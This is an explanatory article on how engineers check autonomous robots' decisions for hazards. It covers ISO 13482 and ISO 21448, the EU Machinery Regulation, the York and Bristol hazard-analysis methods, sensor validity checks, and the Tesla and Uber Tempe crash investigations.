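# Checking robot decisions that could lead to hazardous situations

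## What has to be checked, and who requires it

Checking robot decisions is the part of robot safety that aims to keep a robot's own wrong choices from injuring anyone. For example, a motorised chair that carries a care-home resident from the bedroom to the dining room with nobody steering has to decide whether its passenger is properly seated before it sets off. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, the British national standards body, uses this decision to illustrate the problem, along with the decision at the end of the trip about whether the robot has stopped in a safe place to get off.

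Suppose the passenger is perched on the front edge of the seat, leaning over to pick up a handbag. A pressure sensor in the cushion registers weight, and a camera detects a person in roughly the right place. The software classes the passenger as seated, the chair pulls away, and the passenger falls. The robot made the wrong decision even though the sensor measured the weight correctly, the motors followed the command, and no part was faulty. Staying put can also be the wrong decision. If the chair won't move because a thick coat interferes with the camera's detection of the passenger, that is usually just a nuisance, but it is dangerous during a fire.

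Safety engineers give a few everyday words strict meanings. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international safety standard for personal care robots, usually called ISO 13482, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A *hazardous situation* is one in which a hazard can reach a person. The moving chair is a hazard, and the half-seated passenger is in a hazardous situation. The *planner* is the part of the robot that proposes decisions, whether programmers wrote its rules or a neural network learned them from data. A *checker* is a component that examines the planner's proposals and can block or change them.

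### Three activities called verification

People in this field use the word "verification" for three quite different activities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One task is to check a single decision as the robot makes it. When the planner proposes to drive off, the checker examines that proposal before the motors turn. A *validity check* tests whether the information behind the decision holds right now, for example whether the seat reading is fresh and the camera lens is clear. A *principle check* tests whether the decision satisfies a rule that the designers fixed in advance, such as "never drive while the belt is open". If the proposal fails either check, the robot falls back on something safer, perhaps staying still and asking the passenger to sit back. The checker can wrongly block a departure that would have been safe (a *false stop*) or let through one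 that is unsafe (a *missed hazard*).

Proving a design correct is a different job, done before anyone uses the robot. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the chair's controller and shows that no sequence of inputs ever switches on the drive while the "seated" signal is off. Such a proof covers every case in the model, including cases nobody would have thought to try, but it doesn't show that the signal is correct. In the handbag accident the signal was on, so the passenger fell even though the controller behaved as proven.

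Engineers also test the finished product by putting people or dummies on real chairs, in many postures and wearing many different coats, and recording what the chairs do. Unlike a proof, testing uses the real cushion and camera, but the number of trials is finite and somebody has to think of each posture.

The official definitions are closest to product testing. ISO defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that the robot fulfils its specified requirements, and validation as the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of a specific intended use. If the specification reads "do not move unless the cushion carries at least 25 kilograms", a robotic chair may pass verification but could fail validation, because the rule also lets it move when a passenger heavier than that is sitting on the edge of the seat.

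A checker that runs inside the chair is part of the product, so somebody has to prove it correct or test it too.

### Harm with nothing broken

Machine safety developed around breakage, such as a frayed cable, a stuck relay or a bug that freezes a controller. The car industry calls this tradition functional safety, and the ISO 26262 series of standards governs it. Those standards are based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and they cover faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. The chair never deviated from its intended function, so this kind of analysis would have missed its mistake.

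For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), fills that gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by inadequacies in the function itself. The causes ISO lists include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, lack of robustness when sensor inputs vary, and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. According to the standard's introduction, these causes matter most in systems that use machine learning.

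ISO 21448 covers only series-production road vehicles, but its vocabulary for analysing such events also fits the chair well. An inadequacy can be in the specification, as when the designers never wrote down what the chair should do with a passenger who has a child on their lap. It can also be in performance, as when the specification is fine but the camera cannot distinguish a person sitting back from a person leaning forward. Either kind may have no effect for years until a *triggering condition* activates it. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The system's poor accuracy is the inadequacy, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition. In the chair's case, the triggering condition is the handbag on the floor.

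The next step in the chain is hazardous behaviour (the chair pulls away), which leads to harm if someone who can get hurt is present and nobody regains control in time. ISO separates this from what it calls indirect misuse. For example, a passenger who unbuckles the belt in a moving self-driving car does not cause the car to behave hazardously, but makes any accident worse. The chair's designer has to consider both, and they need different remedies. Better perception might solve the handbag problem, but it would not help a passenger who sat down correctly, passed the check, and stood up halfway along the corridor.

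ISO says that the measures against these inadequacies differ from and complement those against systematic faults, though it concedes that a reader might interpret the inadequacies as such faults. The distinction seems right. Engineers looking for a fault know what correct behaviour looks like and search for departures from it, whereas with a wrong decision it is often hard to say what correct behaviour would have been in situations that nobody has listed. ISO 21448 therefore treats the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios as separate tasks, and has a separate heading for verifying planning algorithms. Following the standard does not guarantee zero risk. A risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in its context by the moral standards of their society, and a manufacturer turns that into a criterion it can test, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic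 statistics.

### The requirement in ISO 13482

ISO 13482, published in February 2014, gave service robots a rule about wrong decisions eight years before ISO 21448 appeared in its present form. It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and handle things, physical assistants such as wearable suits, and person carriers like the chair. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

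Clause 5.12 of the standard is titled "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". It takes up about one page of more than seventy, and errors of localisation and navigation have a separate clause. ISO sells the full text, but the opening is freely available. It requires manufacturers to examine every new design for hazards and lists matters that deserve particular consideration. The first is the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and the hazards that wrong decisions may cause. Later items include people jumping in front of the robot and normal robot movements that people nearby did not expect.

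Theo Jacobs, a researcher at the Fraunhofer institute IPA and an expert on the responsible ISO committee, wrote in euRobotics' *Standardisation Newsletter* in 2017 that the instructions on incorrect autonomous actions and decisions were unique in machinery safety. He explained that these robots work right next to their users and have a high degree of autonomy. Factory robots of that period mostly repeated a programmed path behind a fence, which protected people regardless of what the robot decided.

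According to BSI, manufacturers should reduce the chance that the robot makes an incorrect decision and keep the risk of injury low if it makes one anyway. Both requirements follow from the definition of risk, since the first reduces the probability of harm and the second mostly reduces its severity. To make incorrect decisions by the chair less likely, the manufacturer might add a second sensor in the backrest, a switch in the belt buckle, or a spoken question to the passenger before departure. To keep the risk of injury low, the chair might pull away gently enough that someone on the edge of the seat has time to grab an armrest, and stop at once when the weight on the cushion shifts.

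The advantage of the second route is that it does not depend on anyone foreseeing why the decision will go wrong. A gentle start protects the passenger with the handbag, the passenger with the odd coat, and a passenger whose problem the designers never thought of. But some decisions have no gentle version. If the chair lets a passenger off at the top of a staircase, the height of the staircase determines how bad the fall will be, and designers can only make the mistake rare. Gentleness is also hard to quantify. When ISO published the standard, it warned that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on how much impact causes pain or injury.

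ISO's rules on risk assessment set no general figure for how rare a dangerous wrong decision must be. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. After taking all its protective measures, the manufacturer must evaluate the remaining risk and prove that it is acceptable. This is hard to prove for a decision made on uncertain evidence, because the manufacturer needs to know how often the robot will be wrong with passengers it has not yet carried. To help with this, the committee was preparing a technical report on validation in 2017, with stability tests on ramps and collisions with crash-test dummies. ISO now also has a test method for autonomous decisions.

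The standard is voluntary, as BSI explains to British consumers. However, a company that falsely claims to comply commits a misrepresentation, and after a serious incident a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice, even against a company that never claimed to comply.

### Performance levels

Both routes tend to end in a safety function, such as "no power to the wheels while the belt is open", which can itself fail. Engineers grade its reliability with a *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest), under ISO 13849-1, a general machinery standard. The levels correspond to rates of dangerous failure. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation (about 114 years of continuous running), and level e allows a tenth of that. The designer determines the level a function needs based on how bad the injury could be, how likely the hazardous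 situation is, and whether the person could get out of the way.

A performance level measures how rarely a function fails, not whether the function is suitable for its purpose. A seat belt switch at level d will reliably indicate a closed belt even when the passenger has buckled it behind their back to silence the warning, and this does not count as a failure. A manufacturer can therefore accurately quote a high grade for the circuit that carries out a decision, even though the decision rests on a guess that a closed belt means the passenger is wearing it.

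### A revision that leaves the chair out

ISO has been rewriting the standard, and national standards bodies voted on a draft, *Robotics* (2024), between August and November 2024. The draft changes the standard's subject from personal care robots to service robots, at home and at work. It adds material on cyber security and on robots that ride in lifts, and covers wearable robots in much more detail. One annex, binding on anyone who claims conformity, sets the performance that safety functions must reach, and another gives a worked example of how to determine the required level.

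Clause 4.12 now covers autonomous decisions and actions in five parts: general, inherently safe design, safeguarding and complementary protective measures, information for use, and verification and validation. The middle three follow the usual order of machinery safety, in which the designer first removes the hazard, then guards against what remains, and only then warns the user. The last part, the most relevant here, deals specifically with evidence about decisions, in addition to the general chapter on verification and validation for the whole robot, so a manufacturer can hardly rely on brake and stability tests alone.

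This does not help with the chair, because the committee removed the clauses on person carriers and the draft contains no requirements for transporting people. Once the new edition replaces the old one, the standard will still contain the rule but will no longer cover the decision BSI used to explain it. The problem is still as broad, since a delivery robot that has to judge whether a customer's fingers are clear of its closing hatch makes the same kind of decision with different sensors.

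The revision has not been published yet, so the 2014 edition remains current. ISO's *Robotics*, its project page, lists a final draft in the approval phase, and iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a catalogue entry for the same document, dates that stage from 24 July 2025. The draft was still in that phase in June 2026, with no sign of publication since. ISS's *Robotics*, a page of the Serbian standards institute, lists an April 2026 working draft of a more basic document on safety requirements common to service and industrial robots.

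### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines on the EU market. Unlike standards, which are voluntary, these requirements are mandatory. The regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies to manufacturers from 20 January 2027. Older summaries give 14 January, a difference that IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, attributes to an official correction.

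The Regulation defines machinery broadly, roughly as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a powered drive. The chair easily meets this definition. Some home robots may not come under the Regulation, because it exempts domestic household appliances that fall under the EU's separate rules for electrical or radio equipment.

Manufacturers' basic duty is to build control systems that prevent hazardous situations from arising. In detailing this duty, the European Union requires that faults in the hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and it separately requires the same of errors in the control system's logic. The separate requirement arguably covers wrong decisions made when nothing is broken. For example, a program that treats weight on a cushion as proof of a seated passenger contains a logic error, even if the computer executes it correctly.

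The Regulation has three special rules for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making process of its software-based safety systems. The manufacturer keeps these data for one year, and their only purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks with reasons.
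- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The first of these is the easiest to enforce but helps least with the seated passenger. It limits the robot to its task and space but doesn't cover the decisions the robot makes within those limits. A chair can stay within both, driving down the right corridor at the right speed, while its passenger slides off the front. The recording duty does cover individual decisions, but only after the fact, and only for software that performs a safety function. If the manufacturer has put the judgement "passenger seated" into the ordinary planner, the record of an accident may omit it. This gives designers a reason, besides the engineering ones, to move such judgements into a separate checker. The duty of correction matters most after the first accident or near miss, when the manufacturer has learned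 about a triggering condition and needs a way to change the chairs already in use.

A less conspicuous rule in the same passage may have more effect. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not afterwards change its own settings or rules, even while learning, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The chair may therefore learn that its passenger prefers the route past the garden, but not that perching counts as sitting, even after a hundred trips without incident with a passenger who perches. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. Where relevant, such a machine should also be able to tell its operator what it is going to do and why.

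It is uncertain how far these special rules extend, because the Regulation's list of definitions has no entry for "self-evolving". The rules clearly cover a chair that keeps learning in the care home. It is less clear whether they cover a chair whose neural network was trained in the factory and never changes afterwards, which is probably the more common case. The answer also affects how the chair is assessed, because machines in which self-evolving, machine-learned systems perform safety functions are on the list of products that need the strictest conformity assessment, which involves an outside body. One of the grounds for putting a product on that list is uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment. Under the general principles, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine need only come as close to it as possible.

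Until this summer, makers of machines with AI in them faced both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of that Act's provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need two separate conformity assessments, but that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes.

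The same amendment narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine which AI systems count as high-risk. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the European Union makes clear that systems intended only for convenience, automation or better performance have none. An AI checker that decides whether the passenger is seated clearly meets the definition. The definition also covers components whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people. A planner whose purpose is to get the passenger to dinner would have to qualify this way, and it is debatable whether a wrong decision by a planner with no fault is a malfunction. The Commission could settle this when it drafts the new requirements. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's present rules apply to a company that sells the chair in Europe from late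 January 2027, and a 2014 standard still covers its product.

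## Finding the decisions that can cause harm

A checker can test a decision only if somebody has noticed that the robot makes it. Some decisions are easy to overlook because people make them without thinking. The chair's designers would surely list "turn left or right at the lounge", but perhaps not "treat the trip as finished". ISO/TR 23482-2 (ISO, 2019), a technical report on applying ISO 13482, leaves this work to the manufacturer, who must judge carefully which decisions the robot can make on its own without unacceptable risk. The manufacturer is also fully responsible for those decisions, as long as people use the robot as intended. So before designing any check, the designer needs a list of the robot's decisions and the ways each could go wrong.

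Engineers have long had methods for listing what can go wrong in a machine. In a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), they consider how each part could fail, what would follow and how serious it would be. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies fixed guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" to each element of a design. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues point out in *Building Safer Robots* (2012) that both methods usually start from a block diagram of the system. This works well for finding component failures but gives poor coverage of the hazards that arise while a robot carries out its tasks. An analyst working through the chair's diagram would note that the cushion sensor might read zero, read too high or respond late. None of these failures occurred in the handbag accident, where the sensor gave the right weight.

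This gap mattered less with older machines, because a person made the decisions. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes both conventional and autonomous systems as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a conventional system, a human operator does the understanding and deciding, or software applies rules that a human wrote in advance. When something unusual happens, the operator relies on general knowledge. Without an operator, any gap in the machine's understanding can cause an accident. The paper gives the examples of an office robot that does not recognise blind corners and wet floors as dangerous, or that fails to detect a door because it is transparent.

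### Decision safety analysis

Osborne and colleagues developed decision safety analysis at the University of York. The method starts from a robot's decisions instead of its parts. They tried it on small robots that deliver packages around a three-storey university building. The robots ride the goods lift and open doors through the building's management system.

Analysts first identify the features of the surroundings that could affect a decision. They take these from a description of the robot's *operating domain*, the places and conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a driverless shuttle about to enter a roundabout, a cyclist already on the roundabout is relevant, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind is not.

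Next, the analysts find the decision points and list the options at each. The lists are short because the robot here controls only its speed and direction. A delivery robot approaching a blind corner with an object in its path can continue at the same speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. The analysts draw the decision points and options in a flow chart, which also marks the yes-or-no facts the robot needs before it can choose. They treat establishing those facts, such as whether something is in the path, as part of the robot's understanding, separate from its decision about what to do.

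The third step pairs every option with each combination of what is true and what the robot believes. The corner may or may not be there, and the robot may or may not believe it is, which makes four combinations. With four options, that gives sixteen cases, and Osborne and colleagues print fourteen of them.

The analysts then work out what would happen in each case. If the corner is real and the robot knows about it, carrying on at full speed is hazardous, slowing down may make a collision less severe, taking another route is correct, and stopping is safe but inefficient. If the robot doesn't know about the corner and happens to take another route, it avoids harm only by luck. If it wrongly believes there is a corner and stops suddenly, that may be unsafe, just as a shuttle that brakes for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind. The analysts record each hazardous case in a fixed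 form that names the robot's task, the relevant state of the surroundings and the decision.

Finally, the team looks for remedies. The blind corner produced six safety requirements for different parts of the system. The route planner must take blind corners into account, and the robot must slow to 0.25 metres per second and give audible and visual alerts as it approaches one. The robot must also identify the blind corners on its path and must not detect false ones. The last requirement is for the building's management system to enforce lower speeds near blind corners. That works for corners formed by walls, but not for one that appears when somebody leaves a bag against a desk. The robot needs a depth camera and a map to detect that its view is shorter than normal at that spot. The team finds such causes by running a HAZOP only on the parts of the flow chart that feed into a hazardous decision.

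York has built the same analysis into its broader guidance for writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into eight stages and 31 activities. Analysing the system's decisions is Activity 6. Before that, the designers define what the robot does autonomously, describe its operating domain, and break its operating scenarios into steps. Afterwards, they write up the hazardous scenarios and validate them, for instance through an independent review or a simulation.

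In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard for a robot that detects an object ahead, whereas the blind-corner table in the 2022 paper called it safe but inefficient. The stricter marking seems right for service robots, since a robot stopped in a corridor can get in the way of people trying to leave in a hurry. Hawkins and colleagues also exclude the robot's belief from the definition of a hazardous scenario and treat it only as a possible cause. A collision does the same harm whatever the robot believed, but the belief is still worth recording because it determines which remedy will work.

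### One decision worked through

Suppose a household robot carrying laundry approaches a person standing against a corridor wall. The robot has room to pass if the person stays there. To choose between passing and waiting, it needs to know whether the person will stay put or step out.

| True state | Believed state | Choice | Harm | Resulting check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays aside | Stays aside | Pass | None | None needed |
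| Stays aside | Stays aside | Wait | Person may trip while squeezing past the robot | Limit the wait, then back out |
| Stays aside | Steps out | Pass | None, by luck | Block the pass |
| Stays aside | Steps out | Wait | Someone following may walk into a robot that stops suddenly | Brake gently if distance allows |
| Steps out | Stays aside | Pass | Collision, possible fall | Confirm that the view of the person is clear and recent; limit speed |
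| Steps out | Stays aside | Wait | None, by luck | Confirm that the view of the person is clear and recent |
| Steps out | Steps out | Pass | Collision, possible fall | Block the pass |
| Steps out | Steps out | Wait | Person may trip if the robot fills the corridor | Wait only where a person can get by |

The same collision appears twice and needs a different check each time. If the robot expects the person to step out and passes anyway, the planner's decision is bad, and a principle check with a simple rule will catch it. If the robot expects the person to stay put, passing is a sensible choice, and the same rule would allow it. The designer then needs a validity check on the information behind the belief, or a speed low enough that a collision does little damage. Cases where only luck prevents a collision also need attention, because a test that only counts collisions would record them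 as successes.

The table simplifies a lot. A real robot would estimate a probability that the person will stay, such as 80 per cent, and would have to decide again several times as it passed. Osborne and colleagues left consecutive decisions like these for later work. The category "person" is also too broad. Hawkins and colleagues warn against including "people" in an operating domain without separating children from adults, and note that an impact that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones.

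Finer distinctions make the table grow quickly. Each yes-or-no fact can be true or false, and the robot can believe it or not, so each one multiplies the number of rows by four. With two options, one fact gives 8 rows, three give 128 and five give 2,048. Designers therefore must choose which distinctions to include, and Hawkins and colleagues admit that finding the right level of detail is one of the main difficulties. Older methods have the same problem. According to *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), the number of variables and the uncertainty about human behaviour make it hard for HAZOP to cover assistive robots comprehensively.

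### What the York trial found

For their delivery robots, Osborne and colleagues derived 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and 3 for the building's management system. They then carried out a full HAZOP on every node of their flow charts to see whether they had missed anything. The HAZOP took a long time and ran to 834 lines, but it added no requirements for the robots.

This is good evidence that the method saves work, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because both analyses used the same flow charts. If the charts left out a decision point for meeting a guide dog, both analyses would miss it. The York team says the analysis could also miss critical interactions if the description of the operating domain leaves out a key element. They had tried the method on only one robot system, in a building they could control, and not on robots that work with people on a shared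 task.

### Hazards outside the robot's task

A group at Bristol Robotics Laboratory had already encountered the problem of missing elements. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions on the design of a robot waiter, held between April and June 2011, in which the group applied guidewords such as "omission", "early" and "late" to the robot's tasks. The guidewords identified many internal errors, but the discussion kept returning to the robot's surroundings. The team could not judge how serious it would be for the robot to cross the room too fast without knowing whether it would hit a chair or a child. Their analysis also included only the outside things that were part of the waiter's job.

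Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis is based on the conclusion that a robot must also handle *non-mission* interactions, which are foreseeable encounters unrelated to its job, and that these may account for most of what it must be able to do. The analysis therefore starts with the robot's surroundings. Analysts list background features such as floors and lighting, then obstacles (sorted by shape into points, lines, surfaces and solids), then agents, including machines, animals and people. For each item, they ask how the robot might interact with it, how the interaction could fail, and who would get hurt.

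In the first trial, a group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter and came up with spilled drinks, broken glass and doorsteps. A later study looked at a robot that guides care-home residents to their destinations. Its list included people on stretchers and children who play with the robot, and its worksheet on staircases included the possibility that the robot would mistake the stairs for a wall. A description of the guiding task probably wouldn't have suggested any of these. The categories prompt people to think, but they can't make up for missing knowledge. A student drew up the care-home list by brainstorming, without surveying a care home, and a search-and-rescue trial struggled because nobody present knew enough about rescue work.

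The two methods work well together because the Bristol survey finds things the robot may meet, and the York analysis identifies how it might respond wrongly to them. Osborne and colleagues suggest using a later version of the survey as one way to carry out their first step. In the corridor, a survey might add a dog on a lead. The lead is a line-shaped obstacle, and if it stretches across the corridor, the robot cannot pass safely even though the person is standing well aside.

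ISO/TR 23482-2 takes a different starting point. It contains five worked risk assessments: two for mobile servant robots (one high-risk and one low-risk), one for a person carrier like the chair, and two for physical assistant robots. The manufacturer sets the limits of the robot's use, identifies hazards, and then repeatedly estimates and reduces the risks. It can use ISO 13482 as a checklist of hazards, though ISO warns that the list is not exhaustive. This approach gives more help than the York tables with estimating risk and choosing performance levels. But a designer who starts from "collision" on a checklist still has to work out which decisions could lead to one, and what information would lead the robot to make them. In 2019, ISO considered the autonomy of personal care robots to be low and limited to simple decisions, and it expected to expand the clause on autonomous decisions as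 their autonomy increased.

### Can the list ever be complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can list everything that might happen in an open environment. Hawkins and colleagues accept that somewhere like an urban street has too many possible scenarios to specify exhaustively, and a hazardous scenario that the designers miss gets no analysis and no safeguard. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) also point out, in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, that a calculated probability of failure assumes a complete set of hazards, so any omission makes the safety target wrong.

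Harper and Caleb-Solly also concede that there is no formal proof that the Bristol survey's categories are complete, although the 2014 paper presented them as logically complete. They aim to cover every category, even if no one can cover every instance. They connect this aim to British law, which requires a developer to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A systematic search through all the categories would help to show that the developer could not reasonably have done more. This legal standard is sensible, but meeting it does not make the robot safe because, as they acknowledge, the remaining risk may still be too great to accept.

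York's answer is to restrict the operating domain and have the robot monitor whether it is still inside. The maker of the laundry robot might promise safe operation only on a single floor, with the lights on, in corridors at least a metre wide. Designers can also define a *reduced operating domain* for when something goes wrong. In one of SACE's examples, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed to a place where its passengers can get off safely. Designers also need a minimum risk strategy for when a robot ends up outside its domain anyway. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather and needs some other way to reduce the risk.

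Monitoring the boundary is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and has to cope with rain that gradually turns to sleet. Sensors are noisy and slow, so designers build in a margin. For example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. Sometimes the robot can't measure a condition directly and has to infer it from something else, as when a car uses the setting of its automatic wipers to judge how heavy the rain is. When the boundary is complex, tests can check only some points on it.

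A more basic limit is that a robot can monitor only the conditions somebody thought to write down, such as light level or corridor width. If nobody thought of dogs, the monitoring won't flag the dog lead. In 2014, Dogramadzi and colleagues expected that sophisticated robots would eventually have to identify new hazards for themselves while operating, because the number of possible interactions would grow too fast for people to list. They planned to study this in future research.

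Woodman and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to simplify the places where personal robots work. A company could restrict its robots to homes without children, pets or frequent visitors, but it would lose many customers.

Restriction works best when one measurable limit covers many cases, including ones nobody has listed. A low top speed does this, as does the chair's gentle start. So does a gate at the top of the stairs, which prevents a fall whatever the robot mistakes the stairs for. For cases that no such limit covers, designers have to keep adding to the list after the robot goes on sale. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the listed scenarios with data from systems already in operation, to check whether those systems have encountered situations the designers left out.

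## Checking the information behind a decision

A rule against passing people who may step out did not help the laundry robot, because the robot wrongly expected the person in the corridor to stay put. That robot needs a validity check, which tests the information behind a decision. Robots seldom decide directly from raw sensor readings. Perception software builds a "world model" and keeps updating it, usually from several types of sensor and often with machine learning, and the robot bases its decisions on that model (Molloy, 2022). Errors can come from the sensor, the software that interprets its readings, or the delay between a reading and the robot's movement. Designers therefore use several tests, starting with the simplest.

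### From a possible number to a familiar scene

The simplest test checks whether a reading is within the range the sensor can physically produce. If the laundry robot's distance sensor works from 0.1 to 10 metres, a reading of 40 metres suggests a loose cable or corrupted data. The test misses wrong values within the range, as well as correct values that mislead, like the weight on the chair's cushion in the handbag accident.

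A correct reading also goes out of date. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second towards a person who may start walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The gap between them can shrink by 1.9 metres per second, so a reading 0.4 seconds old may be wrong by up to 76 centimetres. If the robot's plan leaves only 30 centimetres to spare, it needs a reading less than about 0.16 seconds old (0.3 divided by 1.9). A freshness test, which checks the age of a reading, catches delays caused by an overloaded computer or a stalled data link, but it misses a frozen camera if the software puts a new time stamp on the same picture.

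Comparing each reading with the previous one catches errors that a single reading would not reveal. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the tracked person appears to move two metres in that time, the software has probably confused two people. The comparison can also expose a frozen camera. Real images contain a little random noise, so two identical images in a row suggest that the camera may have frozen. However, the comparison misses slow errors. A distance sensor that drifts by a millimetre a minute never shows an impossible jump, but after five hours it is wrong by 30 centimetres.

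A second sensor that measures the same thing in a different way can reveal drift. If a laser scanner puts the person at 2 metres and the camera at 2.3, at least one is wrong, though the two readings alone can't show which. The robot can act on the more dangerous reading, slow down and look again, or combine both readings into a probability. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sensors may be right about something that doesn't settle the question, as when the chair's cushion and camera both correctly detected somebody on the seat.

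The robot also has to check its decision against the current state of the world. It chose to pass because the person was standing against the wall and the corridor was wide enough. The robot should test these *preconditions* again just before it moves and repeatedly as it passes. It can then detect whether the person has stepped away from the wall while the planner was still working out a path. Retesting won't help if nobody wrote down the violated precondition, such as "no dog lead across the corridor", or if the change comes too late for the robot to stop.

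The software can misread the scene even when all these tests pass, because a neural network produces an answer for any image, however strange. The last test therefore estimates how much the current scene differs from the network's training data. It might flag a corridor lined with mirrors. But it misses ordinary-looking scenes that the network misreads, and it rejects some odd-looking ones that the network would have read correctly.

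### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two cameras misses a person once in 1,000 checks. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the person once in a million checks. But if the sun shines straight into both lenses once in 10,000 checks, both miss the person about once in 10,000 checks, a hundred times as often, and reducing their separate errors barely changes that. When one cause makes both sensors fail, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. If two cameras face the same low sun and both show an empty corridor, one doesn't confirm the other. A radar would be a better second sensor because it doesn't depend on daylight.

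The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a possible case of this in cars. In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into FSD, Tesla's partial driving automation, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla had begun moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, as Just Auto reported in March 2026, and had added software to detect when conditions degraded the cameras' view. This validity check is now the subject of the inquiry. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, it counted nine crashes and defined the problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

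Poor visibility is hard to detect from camera images alone, because a road where glare hides a car may look much the same as an empty one. NHTSA has not determined whether Tesla's software is at fault. In a letter sent in July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency still described a "potential failure" and asked Tesla for more data.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the car's decisions from its recorded data. The system reported no sensor failure. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds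 before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
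| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her tracking history and, without earlier positions, treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned her a typical goal, which for a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. It therefore switched between two wrong predictions, that she would stay still and that she would follow the lane. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane.

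Range and freshness tests would not have helped, because the positions were plausible and new. A consistency test could have, since a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle within two seconds. When a label keeps changing, it makes sense to distrust the label, but the positions may still be good. Uber's software instead kept the newest label and discarded the positions. The radar and lidar also produced different labels at the start, but the software was designed to resolve such conflicts by ranking its sensors and favouring recent detections, rather than to treat them as a warning.

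At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer right of an object it treated as stationary. Three tenths of a second later, the object was fully in the car's path. A precondition test correctly detected that the plan was no longer possible, but too late.

Uber's designers also made no provision for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, a flaw that no test on the data could have revealed. Even if the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, though it might have predicted her path from her speed if the classification had lasted. An analysis of decisions is supposed to find this kind of gap in the specification.

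The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

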